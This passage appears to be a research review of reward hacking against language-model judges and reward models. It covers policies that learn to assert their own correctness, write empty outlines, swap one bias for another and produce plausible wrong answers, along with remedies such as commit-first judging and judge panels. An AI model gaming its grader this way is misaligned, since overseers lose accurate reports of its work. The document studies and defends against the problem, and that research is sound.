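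Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers in pairs, showed little of the damage in four of the six biased runs. On VerInstruct, the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench than the one trained without a bias, but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits happened to match the preferences of Arena-Hard's own judge. If so, keeping a language model out of training isn't enough to make it an independent gold standard. WritingBench scores fell in all six biased runs, but on HealthBench the lexical and tone runs were only 0.1 below the clean run.

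### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Judges can also reward self-praise when nobody has added a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL*, a policy trained on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, produced answers that asserted their own correctness. One answer was supposed to derive a formula but contained no derivation. It included claims that the derivation was present, that each section was clearly labeled and that "the response meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it full marks.

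The study's two arms used the same judge but prepared the policy for reinforcement learning differently. In one arm, the policy first learned to imitate complete answers by a stronger model. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token, a method called on-policy distillation. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of answers in the imitation arm and 1.7% in the distillation arm.

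The same judge then regraded the flagged answers under new instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote supporting text for each content item. A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The imitation arm's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distillation arm's from 0.894 to 0.889. The new instructions caused almost all of the imitation arm's drop, since its average was already 0.422 before the quotation check. The judge could evidently detect most of these empty claims once its instructions mentioned them.

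The distillation arm's stable score can't show whether the new instructions also take credit away from honest answers, because too few of its answers were regraded. When GPT-4o-mini graded every answer in a held-out set under similar instructions, the arms' scores were much closer, at 0.682 and 0.735 for a 3-billion-parameter policy and 0.815 and 0.829 for a 7-billion-parameter one. This may be because the answers come from different checkpoints, but the size of the gap may also depend heavily on the judge. Regrading is also a static test, because the study didn't train a policy against the stricter instructions.

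The study shows why protocols being compared need to start from the same policy. The stronger model was told to maximize its rubric score, so the answers it wrote for imitation may have included claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then made more common. An experimenter who tested one protocol from each of these two starting policies could have blamed a protocol for a habit that came from its starting policy.

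Dropping the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run without it, the policy learned to write outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the performance implications, but did neither. The judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, the detection rule flagged 42.6% of answers, though it can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

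### Whether removing one bias is enough

Researchers have corrected length bias more often than any other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization with and without a length correction. GPT-4's comparisons of these summaries with human-written ones served as the gold label. The correction changed the win rate achievable at a given KL divergence, but overoptimization still occurred and may have become worse. At low KL, the corrected policy did worse than the uncorrected one, although its win rates were higher after adjusting for length.

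In the same study, smaller models and models held closer to their starting point relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies on simple features. If they are right, a length correction may look more useful in a small experiment than it would be for a larger policy.

According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, correcting a reward model's length bias before training also frequently failed to prevent the bias during reinforcement learning. The model's developers instead monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without getting better.

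Lamparth and colleagues suggest a reason such corrections fail. Features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user tend to occur together, so when a correction stops one from raising the reward, optimization can increase another instead. They call this reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with either no length penalty or one of two length penalties, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

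| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. The correction therefore caused the damage, which didn't show up in accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

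The experiment shows that a corrected arm can do worse than a raw one, but the reason is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty without estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. The penalty may have overcorrected and rewarded brevity, which could directly hurt answers to open questions. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

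A correction can also reduce a bias measured across all prompts and still fail within individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, four of the five models then preferred shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. As in Landesberg's study, the pooled figure did not show the bias within prompts, which is what matters for best-of-n.

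In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still had biases towards length, agreement with the user, overconfidence and the styles of particular models. For the simpler biases, they adjusted the reward model's internal representation after training. The adjustment needed few labels, reduced the targeted biases without lowering the reward model's quality, and also worked on unfamiliar data. When Lamparth and colleagues later tested this method with best-of-n, true quality improved for four of the five reward models. The two papers share authors, so the later test isn't an independent replication.

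Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested them. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution, and the rest didn't measure the quality of an optimized policy. The review supports, at most, the conclusion that nobody has yet shown a clean success, and some of the corrections may still work well.

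Experimenters can't list every substitute in advance, but searching the training logs can reveal some of them. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues gave an automated agent the prompts, answers and biased scores, but didn't tell it which bias they had added. The agent compared early and late answers, detected exploitation in all six affected runs, and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each training step separately missed three of the six, because a single answer with a friendly closing looks normal.

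### Feedback from psychologists, before and after correction

None of these studies trains policies on both raw and neutralized human ratings and then has experts check the answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences to train a policy to write a counsellor's replies, and measured the policy's quality with MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations graded by a language model. The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

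Baldo and colleagues then corrected the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs of replies from the training logs, each matching a highly rated reply that had none of the known faults with one that had at least one such fault. They added these to the original 30,000 or so samples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the new policy's faults were mostly different from the earlier ones. The reward model's accuracy on its test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so this static test did not indicate how either model would behave in training.

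This comes close to having a raw and a corrected arm but differs from the full design in several ways. A rule based on the original reward model and a list of faults chose the preferred reply in each new pair, so the psychologists didn't rate these pairs. The corrected arm also had about 50% more labels, which should have helped it. No psychologist judged the final replies.

Continuing to correct during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour and could add one to a list of penalties, which a judge then applied to every reply. The MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded this comparison, which could have favoured the method. But when Kimi K3 graded instead, the final scores were 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without.

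Raters cannot detect some of these faults if they see only one answer at a time. A psychologist has no reason to mark down a single reply for beginning with "Okay", which becomes a fault only when most replies begin that way. In a second task, where the reward model had learned from human preferences between short stories, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues also tried training on whole conversations, so that the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies, but quality still peaked and then declined. A two-arm experiment therefore needs a check across many answers from each policy, such as counts of repeated openings and phrases, as well as a gold label for each answer.

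## Making the judge answer before it rates

Baldo and colleagues corrected their reward model's faults as they appeared, but training kept producing new ones. Another approach is to have the judge write its own answer to the question first, then approve the policy's answer only if the two match. Gozel (2026) calls this commit-first judging in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*.

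Zhou tested this method on answers from a policy that had already learned to fool an ordinary judge. The study is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters. All the raters in the experiments described below are models.

### A policy trained on its own verdicts

The policy in the main experiment was Qwen3-4B, trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In each iteration, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing a reference answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. An exact-match check compared its final answers on separate test questions with the known answers. The check was never used in a prompt or a reward, so training couldn't teach the policy to satisfy it.

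Zhou deliberately weakened the policy by requiring a fixed reply format and switching off its reasoning mode. It got only 21% of the test questions right, while the same model got 84% right on a related set of problems when it reasoned step by step. Low accuracy leaves many wrong answers for the judge to approve, which makes the effect easier to measure but also larger than it would be for a policy that could reason.

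During training, the share of test answers that the judge approved rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. These are averages over three runs, each tested on 1,319 questions. In the run that Zhou describes as the most conservative, the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong answers that the judge approved, rose from 0.651 to 0.906. The judge approved about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, so it became worse only at rejecting wrong ones.

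The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient rather than the answers more convincing. Zhou checked this by having the untrained model judge the trained policy's answers to 128 questions. The FPR still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers must have changed.

A control run used the exact-match check as the reward, with the same data and algorithm. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy moved by less than 1 point, so DPO alone doesn't explain the inflated approval. In longer runs of five iterations, approval climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there, with no clear change in accuracy. By then the judge was rejecting few wrong answers. Zhou measures optimization pressure in iterations rather than KL divergence, which makes it hard to compare with other studies.

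When Zhou replaced Qwen with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the FPR rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. An experimenter who had trained only one policy could easily have concluded that this judge was durable.

### Errors that a plain style would keep

After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted from the Qwen policy were shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. A neutralizing protocol that shortened answers, removed formatting and toned down confident language would therefore have left in place most of what misled the judge.

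In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning with separate, fixed judges and found the same rise in approval without a matching rise in accuracy. In a typical example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer, and rewriting it in a plain style would leave the wrong total in place.

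In the Gemma runs where the FPR rose, however, answers became longer, and the share that hit the length limit went from 14% to at least 40%, so shorter answers aren't a general sign of this failure. Presentation may have played a larger part in those runs. A protocol tested only against the Gemma policy could look more useful than it would be against the Qwen one.

### More judges and larger judges

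To test whether other judges would catch what one judge misses, Zhou had several of them re-score the Qwen policy's answers without any further training. The share of wrong answers they accepted was higher for answers from after the policy's training than for those from before. It rose from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times the policy's size, from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. The policy had never trained against any of these judges, so it must have learned errors that convince models in general.

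A strict panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all did. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, barely fewer than Llama alone. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have passed 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 were on questions where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

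Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge becomes more likely to accept them. If the voting rule never turns an extra vote to accept into a rejection, as with unanimous and majority votes, the panel's FPR can't fall. The model doesn't cover judges that respond to something other than plausibility.

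The limits of combining judges were already known for reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because the members made similar errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J judges each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is

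σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ². Under best-of-n, the highest-scoring answer tends to be one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overrating, excluding any constant bias on the prompt, by √(2v log n). Under their simplest assumptions, v is this variance, so five judges would lower the bound by about 23% compared with one, but the bound would still grow with n.

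Watching for disagreement between the judges doesn't solve the problem either. If all of them overrate an answer by the same amount, they give it the same scores they would give an answer that really was that much better. Only an outside check, such as an exact match, can tell these cases apart.

Shared errors can also make a panel too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The trained models then refused to name 85 to 95% of such capitals that they had known before training. Wrongful rejections like these wouldn't raise the FPR, but they would lower the approval–accuracy gap and could hide a rise in wrongful approvals.

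### Committing to an answer first

Having a judge solve the problem itself is an older idea. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers to each question in two orders. By default, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. When told to solve the problem first, with the answers in view, it made this error in 6 cases, often because it repeated the mistake in the answer it was judging. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate step and then received its own solution as a reference.

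Zhou compared similar instructions on answers from the trained Qwen policy. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, the FPR was 0.719. In the commit-first version, the judge could still see the policy's answer but had to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two. It accepted the policy's answer only if they matched, and the FPR fell to 0.012. The test covered only 128 questions, so an FPR of 0.012 means the judge accepted about one wrong answer. A Llama judge that committed first had an FPR of 0.035.

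In a third version, blind solving, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the verdict depends on whether the two answers match. Its FPR on the full test set was 0.010 after training, and it still accepted 97% of correct answers.

Zhou tested most of these remedies only by using them to re-score answers from a policy trained against the plain judge, which is a static test. For three of them, Zhou also trained a new policy with the remedy as its reward.

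| Judge or protocol | FPR on answers trained against the plain judge | After training against the remedy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute prompt | 0.719 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | Approval–accuracy gap of 0.40 |
| Unanimous panel of three | 0.55 | FPR of 0.73 |
| Commit-first, answer in view | 0.012 | Not tested |
| Blind solving | 0.010 | FPR of 0 |

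When the policy trained against the panel, accuracy didn't change, but the panel's FPR rose from 0.41 to 0.73. The FPR of Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also rose, from 0.56 to 0.85.

Zhou attributes the drop from 0.719 to 0.012 to commitment alone, but the two prompts may also have allowed different amounts of reasoning. The plain judge could write at most 256 tokens. The committing judge evidently reasoned at some length before answering, because it was right 97% of the time, while the same model got only about 30% of these questions right with its reasoning switched off. If the recompute prompt allowed less reasoning, that could explain part of the difference. Commit-first judging also replaces the judge's overall impression with a rule that only a match counts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this rule from the effect of answering first.

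When blind solving supplied the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In the Gemma experiment, where Qwen3-4B did the solving, the FPR stayed near 0.005 in all three runs. But the policies had little success in raising this reward. In the Gemma runs, the share of answers that passed started at 0.246 and ended between 0.211 and 0.258. The flat FPR is encouraging, but policies that hardly increased their reward haven't tested the protocol much. Longer training might teach them to reproduce the judge's own mistakes.

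### Two limits on wrongful approval

Zhou derives one limit for a judge that scores an answer it has been shown and another for a judge that answers independently. The first follows from the earlier formula, in which the gap is (1 − accuracy) × FPR minus accuracy × FNR. The FPR can't exceed 1 and the FNR can't be negative, so

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy.

This is true of any rater, since nobody can approve more than 100% of answers. Zhou found that training brought the gap close to its limit when accuracy was low.

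| Policy and task | Limit (1 − starting accuracy) | Gap after training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |

The last row comes from a single run on a different set of problems. The judge in that run approved more than half of the wrong answers, even though the gap was small, at under 9 points.

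The second limit applies when a judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match. If it accepts a wrong answer, its own answer must be the same wrong one. So among the questions that the policy got wrong, the judge can't accept more answers than it gets wrong itself:

FPR ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's solving accuracy on those questions. Independence matters because an experimenter measures s with the judge working alone. A judge that has already read a convincing wrong answer may copy it, and then it will be wrong more often than s suggests.

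Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 0.07. The FPR under blind solving was well below this because two wrong answers often differ. With the recompute prompt, the FPR was ten times the limit. If the judge was solving and comparing as instructed, the policy's answer must have influenced its solution.

The limit can rise during training, though, because s covers only the questions that the policy still gets wrong. Suppose a judge solves 93 of 100 questions, and a policy learns to give the judge's answer to all 100. The policy is then wrong only on the 7 questions that the judge also gets wrong, and the judge accepts all 7 answers, so the FPR is 1. Since s is zero on these questions, the inequality no longer rules out any FPR.

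But only 7 answers in 100 are both wrong and approved. That share cannot exceed the share of questions the judge gets wrong, however hard a policy is optimized. For the plain judge in the conservative run, it was about 0.72. An experimenter testing a commit-first protocol should therefore report the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved, alongside the FPR.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

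A judge that solves 93% of questions can wrongly approve at most 7% of all answers, but one that solves 30% can wrongly approve up to 70%. The main experiment favoured commit-first judging because it switched off the policy's reasoning, which left the policy far weaker than a judge built on the same model. Developers often need ratings most on tasks near the limit of what their models can do, where the judge may be no better than the policy.

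Zhou tested weaker and stronger judges on programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and hidden unit tests determined which were correct. Each judge then selected one of the 16 by best-of-n, scoring them either directly or after committing to its own solution.

| Judge | Gap at n = 16, plain | Gap at n = 16, commit-first |
|---|---|---|
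| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 0.225 |

Answering before rating made the 1.7B judge worse, and most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, but the 14B judge improved almost no further. The first version asked the judge only to sketch an algorithm. Requiring a complete program gave a similar pattern, with gaps of 0.664, 0.231 and 0.197 for the 1.7B, 8B and 14B judges.

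The exact-match limit doesn't strictly apply here, because two correct programs can look different. The judge has to decide whether the policy's program agrees with its own solution, and a plausible program may influence that decision. This could explain why a substantial gap remained even with the largest judge. Selection pressure was also low, because the judges only accepted or rejected each program and ties were broken at random, so selection couldn't favour the most convincing of the accepted programs.

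Gozel applied more optimization pressure and showed what happens when a judge commits to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python functions in each of twelve rounds, and the two with the best scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from the pass rate on visible tests and half from the verdict of a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A hidden test suite supplied the gold label. On two of the four tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to exploit, and the other two tasks had opposite results.

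One task was to merge number ranges that touch. The search found a program that also merged ranges with a gap between them, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The ordinary judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. In two runs with this judge, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. With commit-first judging, no programs did so in either run. In the cases where Gozel recorded the solution Opus had committed to, that solution was correct.

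In the other task, reading durations written as text, Opus's own solution was wrong because it accepted malformed input. The number of high-scoring wrong programs rose from 37 and 41 under the ordinary judge to 50 and 75 under commit-first judging. One of the commit-first runs apparently converged on programs that repeated the judge's mistake. Its final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden tests on average, exactly the same as Opus's solution, but the evaluator gave them 0.99.

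Gozel suggests checking in advance whether a judge can solve the task, and the check cost pennies in this experiment. Neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ever solved the durations task. Opus solved the ranges task in one of three attempts, while Haiku solved it in all three. As an ordinary judge, Haiku let through only 4 high-scoring wrong programs out of 96, so the more capable model isn't always the safer judge.

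However, the check doesn't fully explain the success on the ranges task. A commit-first judge solves each task only once per run, and a judge that succeeds a third of the time would usually commit to a wrong solution, so the two good runs may have been partly lucky. The experiment is also small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

Commit-first judging also requires that the policy cannot change the judge's answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a reward that used the majority answer among the policy's own attempts as the reference. By step 846, a policy trained on science questions wrote sensible working, sometimes including the correct result, and then gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. It received full marks because all its attempts agreed. A similar collapse could defeat commit-first judging if the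 model that commits to an answer is also the one being trained.

Exact matching also restricts commit-first judging to tasks with short, checkable answers. Two good essays or pieces of medical advice won't match word for word, so a judge would have to decide which differences matter, and presentation could again influence its judgment. Zhou suggests having judges commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests for such tasks, but leaves this to future work. Human raters would also need enough time and knowledge to reach their own answer, and those who can't may defer to the policy's answer.

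## How soon and how far a judge is fooled

Commit-first judging works well only if the judge can solve the task. A judge that only rates the answers it sees may also resist longer if it is more capable, but its own ability may matter less than how much more capable it is than the policy. Wang, who was not on the CHERRL team, trained two small policies against eight judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* to find out which matters more. All the raters in the experiments below are automated.

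### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, the smaller solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Four of them judged both policies, three judged only the smaller policy, and one judged only the larger, which makes 12 pairs of policy and judge.

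Each judge stayed fixed during training. It saw a problem and a solution, without the known answer, and answered in one word whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a graded score based on how much more probability the judge gave to "Yes" than to "No". The training algorithm, GRPO, had the policy write eight answers to each problem and rewarded each one relative to the others. Wang trained for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each pair two to four times.

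Wang is the only author. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. Each of the seven stages had a written plan. Wang recorded a digital fingerprint of each plan before the runs and lists the departures from it.

### Fooled fraction, onset and plateau

Before training, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pair at the score that 80% of the starting policy's correct answers reached. From then on, any answer at or above that score counted as approved. FPR₀ is the false positive rate on the starting policy's answers, and FPR is the rate later in training. The fooled fraction is

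h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀).

The numerator of h is the rise in the false positive rate, which for a neutralizing protocol would be its residual persuasion. The denominator is the largest rise possible. So h is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge approves every wrong answer. For example, when the 0.5B policy trained against the Llama 8B judge, the rate rose from 0.28 to 0.76, which is 0.48 out of a possible 0.72, so h is 0.67.

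The same rise in FPR gives a larger h for a judge that was lenient at the start. A rise from 0.10 to 0.40 gives an h of 0.33, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 gives 0.75. A study that reports h should therefore report both FPRs as well.

Onset is the first step at which h reaches a set level and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang used levels of 0.3 and 0.5. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. In the table, AUC measures the judge's quality before training. It is the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one.

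| Judge | Policy | AUC | FPR before training | FPR, steps 101–150 | Plateau (h) | Onset at h = 0.3 (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 49 |
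| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 45 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 19 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 34 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 23 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 13 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 18 |

### Half of all wrong answers, or nearly all

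Late in training, the strongest judge, Qwen 7B, approved about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges approved 76 to 99% of them. Averaged over its runs, no pair gained more than 4 points of accuracy on the held-out problems. With 200 problems the standard error is about 3.4 points, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. Accuracy collapsed against some of the weaker judges. The 0.5B policy fell from 33% to 9% against Qwen 1.5B and to 2% against OLMo 1B.

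The rise in FPR wasn't just a result of easier mistakes disappearing. Wang recalculated h for the Qwen2.5 judges on 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every attempt before training, and the plateaus were close to those for all problems. Longer or more elaborate answers didn't explain the rise either, since in the eleven pairs with Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo judges, the wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than those that failed. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang and Claude read, 127 used the wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity.

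The gold label had its own errors, mainly where the judge was strongest. The label was based on the last number in an answer, so "240 oysters in 2 hours" counted as 2. Among 50 supposedly wrong answers that Qwen 7B had accepted from the 1.5B policy, 12 were right, compared with 5 of 250 from five other pairs. Correcting this lowers the plateau for that pair from 0.41 to 0.37.

The level chosen for onset can also change the result. For Qwen 7B, onset at h = 0.5 appeared to come twice as late with the smaller policy as with the larger one (192 steps against 90). At h = 0.3, the difference nearly vanished (49 against 45). The higher level was just above this judge's plateau, so small fluctuations determined whether a run reached it, and three of the four runs with the smaller policy never did. Wang's preregistered rule therefore indicated an effect of policy size, which Wang rejected after seeing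 the result at h = 0.3. Showing the whole curve of h avoids this problem and also reveals when a plateau isn't flat, as with the Llama 3B judge and the smaller policy, where h kept rising after step 150.

### Judge quality and the capability gap

Kenton and colleagues found that their policy exploited a fixed judge faster when they weakened the judge. But weakening a judge reduces both its quality and its lead over the policy, so this result can't show which one matters. A crossed design, which pairs several judges with several policies, can separate the two because it includes judges of different quality with similar leads over their policies.

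Wang measures the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the starting policy's accuracy:

gap = log(AUC/(1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)).

The gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 for the 0.5B policy and the Qwen 3B judge, and about 1.5 for the 1.5B policy and the Qwen 7B judge. If the gap determined how long a judge resists, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B one, but its onset at h = 0.3 came 2.6 times sooner and its plateau was 0.40 higher. Another comparison that Wang chose in advance, between the Qwen 1.5B and 3B judges, gave a result in the same direction.

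Better judges, as measured by AUC, tended to have lower plateaus. Over the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between plateau and AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo families, larger judges had lower plateaus, though the difference for OLMo was borderline.

A likely reason is that training amplifies mistakes the judge already accepts, and a better judge accepts fewer from the start. On a problem about a city's population, where the correct answer is 12,000, the untrained 0.5B policy wrote two wrong solutions. The Qwen 3B judge rejected the one that answered 7,000 but accepted the one that answered 14,500, with a score of 0.32. By step 22 of training, the policy had written a solution that answered 1,550 and scored 0.68.

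However, AUC doesn't fully determine the plateau. On the smaller policy's answers, Qwen 3B and Llama 8B both had an AUC of 0.84, but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67. Size doesn't reliably predict the plateau across families either, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

The 12 pairs also can't formally separate judge quality from the gap. For a given policy, the gap is the log-odds of AUC minus a constant, so ranking the judges by gap or by AUC gives the same order. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the two measures, and the study had just two policies, so adding policies of different strengths would help more than adding judges. The plateau's correlation with the gap was weaker than its correlation with AUC, at −0.30, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95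 to 0. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The study also had no judge clearly weaker than its policy. Qwen3 0.6B was smaller than the 1.5B policy but solved about as many problems.

Wang limits the finding about AUC to general-purpose models used as judges without further training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based verifiers, which check answers to mathematics problems, were more accurate than rule-based ones in static tests but more vulnerable to exploitation during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin compared a trained verifier with the model it was built from. The trained verifier had higher static accuracy (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

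### What the correct reward achieved

If accuracy stays flat when a judge provides the reward, the judge may have rewarded the wrong things, or the training may have been too short to teach the policy anything. To find out which, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward and tested the policies on 500 held-out problems. After 150 steps, the 1.5B policy had gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B policy had gained 2.2 points, which could be chance (−1.5 to 5.9).

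So the judges' errors can explain the lack of improvement only for the larger policy. The smaller one might not have improved detectably under any reward, so even a perfect rating protocol could have looked useless when tested on it. For the larger policy, the evidence is weakest with Qwen 7B as the judge. Accuracy stayed at 61%, but with only 200 problems, a gain of a few points could have gone undetected. The evidence is much clearer with Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3B, where accuracy fell by 17 to 18 points.

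### Rising accuracy from less varied sampling

The accuracy of the policies' training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairs before falling again. For the 0.5B policy against Qwen 7B, it rose from 0.23 to 0.47. These gains may not reflect real learning, because the policy samples its training answers at random from its full distribution, whereas the held-out test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

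Sharpening means that training makes a policy give its greedy answer more often when sampled. If the greedy answer to a problem is right but only half of the policy's random samples are, training it to give the greedy answer nearly every time raises its sampled accuracy on that problem to nearly 100%, even though greedy decoding already solved it.

Wang tested for sharpening by having each policy answer every held-out problem with one greedy answer and four random samples, before training and after 50 steps. Against the Qwen 3B judge, the 1.5B policy gained 23 points on random samples but only 3.5 on greedy answers (−2.4 to 9.4). The 0.5B policy gained 13 points on random samples and 0.4 on greedy answers. Most of the improvement came from problems that greedy decoding already solved. On the remaining problems, the 1.5B policy's sampled accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.22, so it improved a little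 beyond sharpening.

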